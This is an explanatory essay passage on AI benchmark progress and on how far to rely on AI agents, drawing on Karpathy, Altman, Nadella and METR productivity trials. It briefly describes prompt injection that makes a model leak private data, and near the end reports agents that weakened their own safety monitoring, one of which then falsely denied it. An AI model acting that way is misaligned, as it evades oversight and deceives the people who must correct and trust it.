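Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbols, calls the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though he doubts how robust the ability is and regrets that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works. Case and Danger report a small experiment that also supports the combined approach in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They added a purely symbolic program to the neural system that had won the 2025 ARC contest, and the combined system scored 31.5% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with the 2025 winning score of 24%.

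Size alone doesn't explain the gains either. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. GPT-4.5, a far larger model, had scored zero.

Chollet seems to have been right that AI systems needed to build something like a program for each new problem, but too pessimistic about whether LLMs could learn to do so. A general-purpose LLM learned to do much of this itself, and OpenAI credits "big bets" on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the two phases that Kaplan wanted to scale. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's design to rule out that it uses an idea closer to Chollet's.

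### New mathematics as a test of novelty

In 2026 AI systems solved several open mathematical problems, which have no answers to memorise. Puzzle benchmarks, by contrast, can leak into training data, and developers can practise on similar puzzles. OpenAI's models proved the cycle double cover conjecture, and Astra helped to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Faisal also lists a Riemann hypothesis proof that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers.

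These results make it very hard to say that LLMs only repeat what they have seen. They are less decisive on Chollet's narrower point, because mathematics is among the subjects that training covers best, and it is ideal for reinforcement learning because a computer can check a proof. The Unique Games proof is stronger evidence of novelty, since a specialist thought its construction was completely new.

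For a few weeks in the summer, the model Sol seemed to illustrate the distinction, because it could settle a famous conjecture but scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can play. OpenAI wrote that it was "puzzled", but if the knowledge-coverage diagnosis was right, this gap was to be expected. Then better memory tripled Sol's score and Astra nearly finished the test, so whatever separated the two abilities was not a lasting barrier.

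### What each man said next

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet expected AGI in about 2030 and was still explaining why existing systems might be hitting limits, in Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. After GPT-6 Astra, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought the date forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Kaplan had titled a lecture in April 2025 *Human Level AI by 2030*, so for a time the advocate of scaling and its best-known critic were giving nearly the same year.

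ARC Prize still says that Astra is not AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, a measure of efficiency that ARC Prize had expected to keep separating humans from AI. But Astra is far more expensive than people. Its best run cost $18,817, enough for ARC Prize to pay people to attempt nearly 1,500 games.

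The foundation is now preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, to test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, though critics might call a new test moving the goalposts. A more awkward fact for Chollet's side is that ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months.

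Kaplan later turned to what happens if scaling works. In December 2025 he gave The Guardian an interview about whether to let AI train itself, which Buteau's *Lessons from Jared Kaplan* lists under the title *The biggest decision yet*. He expected people to face that decision between 2027 and 2030, and thought it could bring either an explosion of useful progress or a loss of control. He had already told the students at Startup School that Anthropic was using AI to write some of its training tasks and wanted AI to supervise more of the training.

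If AI can do that research well, the dispute with Chollet matters less to when human-level AI arrives. Even if another new idea is necessary, as test-time adaptation was in 2024, scaled-up systems might find it.

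## Karpathy, Altman and Nadella on how far to rely on AI agents

Kaplan and Chollet disagreed about what AI systems could learn to do. On the second day, Karpathy asked how people should work with systems that were already very useful but still made strange mistakes. Nadella, who spoke just before him, thought the hard part was changing how companies work.

### Programs written in English

In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy divided software into three kinds. Software 1.0 is code that a programmer writes. Software 2.0 is the numbers inside a neural network, which are set by training, so the programmer mostly chooses the data. Software 3.0 is a prompt, a set of plain-language instructions to an LLM.

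His example was a program that decides whether a text is positive or negative. A programmer could write rules in Python, perhaps counting words like "great" and "awful". They could also collect thousands of labelled examples and train a small neural network on them. Or they could show an LLM a few labelled examples in a prompt and ask it to label a new text.

Karpathy had led the AI work on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. As the neural networks improved, his team used them to replace ordinary code, including the code that combined images from different cameras. He expected prompts to spread through existing software in a similar way, but he told the students to learn all three approaches (ordinary code, neural networks and prompts) because each has advantages.

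Karpathy thought LLMs most resembled the operating systems of the 1960s. The model acts as the processor, and its context window, the text it can take into account at once, acts as working memory. Computers were then so expensive that many people shared one remotely, as they now share models in data centres. Typing to ChatGPT reminded him of typing commands into a terminal before windows and icons existed. If he was right, most of the useful software around the models had yet to be written, which left opportunities for the would-be founders in the audience.

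Karpathy called LLMs "people spirits", simulations of people built from human writing. They remember far more than any person, but their abilities are uneven. A model that solves hard problems might insist that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They also lack lasting memory, a gap Kaplan had named the day before. An LLM does not get better at a job by doing it, and it loses whatever was in its context window by the next session. LLMs are gullible too. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and a model that reads the page may follow them and leak private data.

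### Keeping the AI on a leash

Karpathy's answer to these faults was partial autonomy, in which the AI generates work and a person verifies it, repeating this loop as quickly as they can. An agent can write 1,000 lines of code almost instantly, but he still had to check that the code did the right thing and had no bugs or security holes, so faster generation didn't help him if he couldn't keep up.

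Karpathy suggested making the AI's work easier to check and giving it less to do at a time. The code editor Cursor marks deleted lines in red and new ones in green, and the user accepts or rejects a change with a keystroke, which is much quicker than reading a description of the change. He also worked in small steps and wrote specific prompts, since a vague request is more likely to produce something that fails the check and has to be redone.

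Cursor's "autonomy slider" lets the user decide how much to hand over to the AI. At the lowest setting, the AI only completes what the user is typing. The user can also have it change a selected passage, a whole file or the entire project. A programmer might let it change the entire project for a throwaway experiment, but use only completion for code that handles payments.

Karpathy's example was his own app, MenuGen, which generates pictures of the dishes from a photograph of a restaurant menu. He made it by "vibe coding", his term for telling an AI what you want and accepting the code it writes, and had a demo running on his laptop within a few hours. Turning it into a real service, with logins, payments, a domain name and a server, took another week, and hardly any of that was programming. He spent the week in a web browser, following instructions about which page to open and which button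 to click, and asked why he was the one doing this.

Karpathy wanted companies to rebuild their services so that agents could use them. A website could offer a plain-text file explaining what the site is for. Documentation could replace each "click here" with a command that an agent can run, as the web-hosting company Vercel was already doing. Agents could sometimes click buttons themselves, but Karpathy said this was still expensive and difficult. Agents therefore couldn't do some work in 2025 because companies had designed it for people with a mouse, and redesigning it could help as well as improving the models.

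### A year of agents or a decade

In 2013 a friend at the self-driving car company Waymo took Karpathy for a 30-minute ride around Palo Alto. The car made no mistakes, and he thought self-driving was about to arrive. Twelve years later, he said, engineers were still working on it, and cars that looked driverless still relied on a lot of human help. He therefore worried when he heard people call 2025 the year of agents, and expected "the decade of agents" instead.

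He could learn little from one perfect ride. If a car makes a serious mistake an average of once every ten hours, it still has about a 95% chance of getting through any particular half hour without one. But someone who drives for an hour a day would face a serious mistake about every ten days. Wang quotes one of Karpathy's slides, "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()", which is programmer's shorthand for saying that a demo has to work once and a product has to work every time.

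Karpathy's comparison with self-driving cars doesn't fit coding agents well. A programmer can test an agent's change and discard it before it affects anyone, which isn't possible with a mistake a car makes on the road. An agent can therefore be useful for writing code long before it is as reliable as a self-driving car needs to be. Karpathy's warning applies better to agents that send money, delete files or do anything else that is hard to undo.

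The day before, Tan had used the phrase that worried Karpathy, crediting it to OpenAI's Greg Brockman. According to the Singju Post transcript, Altman answered by describing how users can give a task to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, or to its Deep Research tool, and get back a proposal. He made his comparison with a very junior employee in this context. He said a lot of the world's work is done at a computer in chunks of a few hours, after which somebody decides whether the result is good enough. He thought developers could build many such products with the existing model, o3, whose price had fallen by 80% in a week. This was part of his argument that products lagged far behind what models could do.

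Altman's version also has a person checking at the end, so he and Karpathy disagreed less than "year" and "decade" suggest. They differed on how much the AI should do between checks. Karpathy wanted to see each small change, while Altman was happy to let the AI work for hours first. Fewer checks save time only if the person can judge the finished result without retracing the agent's steps, which is easy for a program with good tests but hard for a research report full of plausible claims. Altman also looked forward to a computer he could trust to run his day without interrupting him, which goes well beyond the role of a junior employee.

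### Nadella on organisations and energy

Nadella didn't like comparing AI to people. According to *CEO Satya ahare*, a rough machine transcript of the session, he called "artificial intelligence" the worst name anyone could have picked and said he thought of AI as a tool.

When Tan asked what most limited the spread of AI, Nadella said change management. He recalled how multinational companies made sales forecasts before PCs. Offices exchanged faxes and annotated memos, and might not finish a forecast before the quarter ended. Then people started emailing spreadsheets for colleagues to fill in, and the whole process changed. He expected work to change in the same way for someone directing 99 agents, because the job would be different. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had already merged design, product and some engineering roles into a job it called "full stack builder".

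Nadella's view on checking agents' work was close to Karpathy's. He said vibe coding was fantastic until the AI did something he didn't understand, and that his favourite feature of GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, was now the log of changes that agents had made. He expected software engineers to become more like development managers, who are responsible for quality without writing every line. He also gave a legal reason for human checking, which better models won't remove. Until the law changes, he said, people and institutions are liable for what an agent does, so they need tools to find out what it is doing. He wanted agents to have identities and "entitlements", meaning explicit limits on what they may do.

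His other theme was energy. "If you're going to use energy, you better have social permission," he said. He thought the industry had about five years to show that AI was producing real gains in health care, education and productivity, measured in economic statistics and not just AI benchmarks. That is a more demanding test than most speakers set themselves, since a company can do well on benchmarks while the public sees only higher electricity bills. As an example, he said an LLM connected to the medical records system could save so much clerical work in discharging hospital patients that it would pay for itself, but he gave no figures.

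Nadella posted a clip of the talk on LinkedIn, where one skeptical reader asked whether "productivity" was becoming a code word for fewer jobs.

### How programmers received Karpathy's talk

The keynote's most critical audience was on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers run by Y Combinator. One long thread, copied on frontpage, began with the unofficial transcript. Several programmers recognised the MenuGen problem. One said he spent more time working out how to run projects than changing their code, and another said Claude did the first 90% without trouble and then started flailing. A commenter called alganet objected to the leash itself, writing, "I don't want control, I want to understand it." For him, prompting took away the reward of working out how something functions. That is partly a matter of taste, but it also matters in practice, because programmers who don't understand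 the code are poor judges of it.

Marton Trencseni, a data science manager, disputed the history in *Karpathy* (2025). He pointed out that the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser and Microsoft Word still run on handwritten code, and that neural networks had taken over only special areas such as self-driving and speech recognition. Most companies don't have the data to train their own neural networks. He thought the bigger change was "Software 1.5", in which LLMs help people write ordinary code.

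He seems to be right. Tesla was an unusual case, with huge amounts of data and a task, recognising things on a road, that nobody can specify in rules. The rules for a bank's ledger can be written down. The objection weakens Karpathy's advice less, since he had told students to learn all three approaches. In another Hacker News discussion, which Trencseni summarises, Karpathy explained that the version numbers were categories, not a ranking. Trencseni agreed with him that people must stay in the loop and need faster ways to check the work, which is the point that matters most for agents.

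### Whether human checking is still the limit

A month after the conference, METR published a trial that tested this, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which is close to the set-up Karpathy had praised.

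They expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. If a task took 60 minutes without AI and about 71 with it, reviewing and cleaning up would account for roughly six minutes. Even without that time, the task would take about five minutes longer than working without AI. In early 2025, the time developers spent checking the AI's work held them back less than how often that work failed the check, after they had already spent time prompting and waiting.

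AI also had the least to add for these developers, because they knew their projects very well and the projects were large and had strict standards. In a later talk, *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, Becker (2025) explained that before a plausible change is acceptable, someone has to confirm that it solves the problem, breaks nothing else, follows the project's conventions and is clean enough for others to maintain. A newcomer to the project may not notice where a change falls short of these requirements.

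METR tried again from August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

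Both later intervals include the possibility of no change, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 without it. Others had already moved on from Karpathy's tight loop of small changes to running several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any task had taken.

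METR (2025) thought the firmest lesson of the original trial was that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. That is a reason to be cautious about METR's own survey of May 2026, in which technical workers said AI had doubled the value of their work. METR notes that its own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

By autumn 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each contributing, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). An engineer who needed ten minutes to read a day's code in 2024 would now need seven and a half hours to read it with the same care. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review, but at that volume they can't be reviewing in the way Karpathy described. More code is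 not the same as more useful work. Epoch AI observes that without AI, engineers using Codex would have built less, or something different, rather than write all that code by hand.

Anthropic also estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. An agent that leads a research project does much more than the very junior employee that Altman compared agents to.

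One way out of the bottleneck is to let a machine do the checking. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before a proof would succeed. Some of the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Proofs like these used to take experts years, and the one for the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years.

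A small, trusted program checks such a proof, so a person doesn't have to read it line by line. But someone still has to decide what to prove. A payment system can be free of memory errors and still send money to the wrong account if nobody stated that it shouldn't. People therefore check the statement of what the software should do, which is usually much shorter than the software but can be harder to get right.

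Checking only the finished work also misses what an agent does along the way. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. A reviewer who looked only at the final code could have approved it without knowing that the monitoring had been weakened. Nadella's entitlements protect better against this than Karpathy's coloured lines, because they restrict the agent's actions before anyone reviews its work.

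### What Karpathy said next, and the pace of institutions

In October 2025 Karpathy was, if anything, more pessimistic than he had been on stage. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents were "cognitively lacking" and that fixing their problems would take about a decade (Coacci, 2025). He was using a demanding definition of an agent, which Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, described as an employee or intern you would hire. Willison prefers a different definition and had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before.

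Within months Karpathy was describing a sharp improvement in coding agents. By 20 April 2026, when he spoke at an event described in Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), he was talking about "agentic engineering", professional software work done largely through agents. He had also given up on MenuGen. Aktagon's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026) reports that he could now give Google's Gemini a photo of the menu and ask it to add pictures of the food. "That app shouldn't exist," he said. The model did the whole job itself, which made the logins and payments unnecessary, so no agent had to learn to do his week of clicking. Tan and Altman had imagined something similar when they discussed software that an AI makes on the spot.

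Karpathy still thought AI's abilities were uneven. He now explained this by saying that AI automates fastest where a machine can verify the result, which fits Kaplan's point about rewards. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0, Jagged Intelligence* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) gives his example of a model that could rework 100,000 lines of code but advised him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though he would need the car there. He also still followed his own advice when using AI. An AI wrote the *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026) on his blog, and he says that he read it and found no glaring mistakes.

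Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see the same divide in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a machine can verify and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. Narayanan had earlier written, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though jobs would change radically.

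This is Nadella's argument about change management with more support, and he has kept making it. At Davos in January 2026 he said that companies that don't change how they produce things "will be stuck", according to Angelo (2026). Anthropic is a partial counterexample, since Claude went from leading almost none of its research to leading a quarter of it in six months. But Anthropic builds the agents, employs people who know their faults, and can change its own procedures without asking anyone. A hospital that wants an agent to discharge patients has to persuade its doctors, insurers and regulator, and it will still be liable if the agent discharges the wrong patient.
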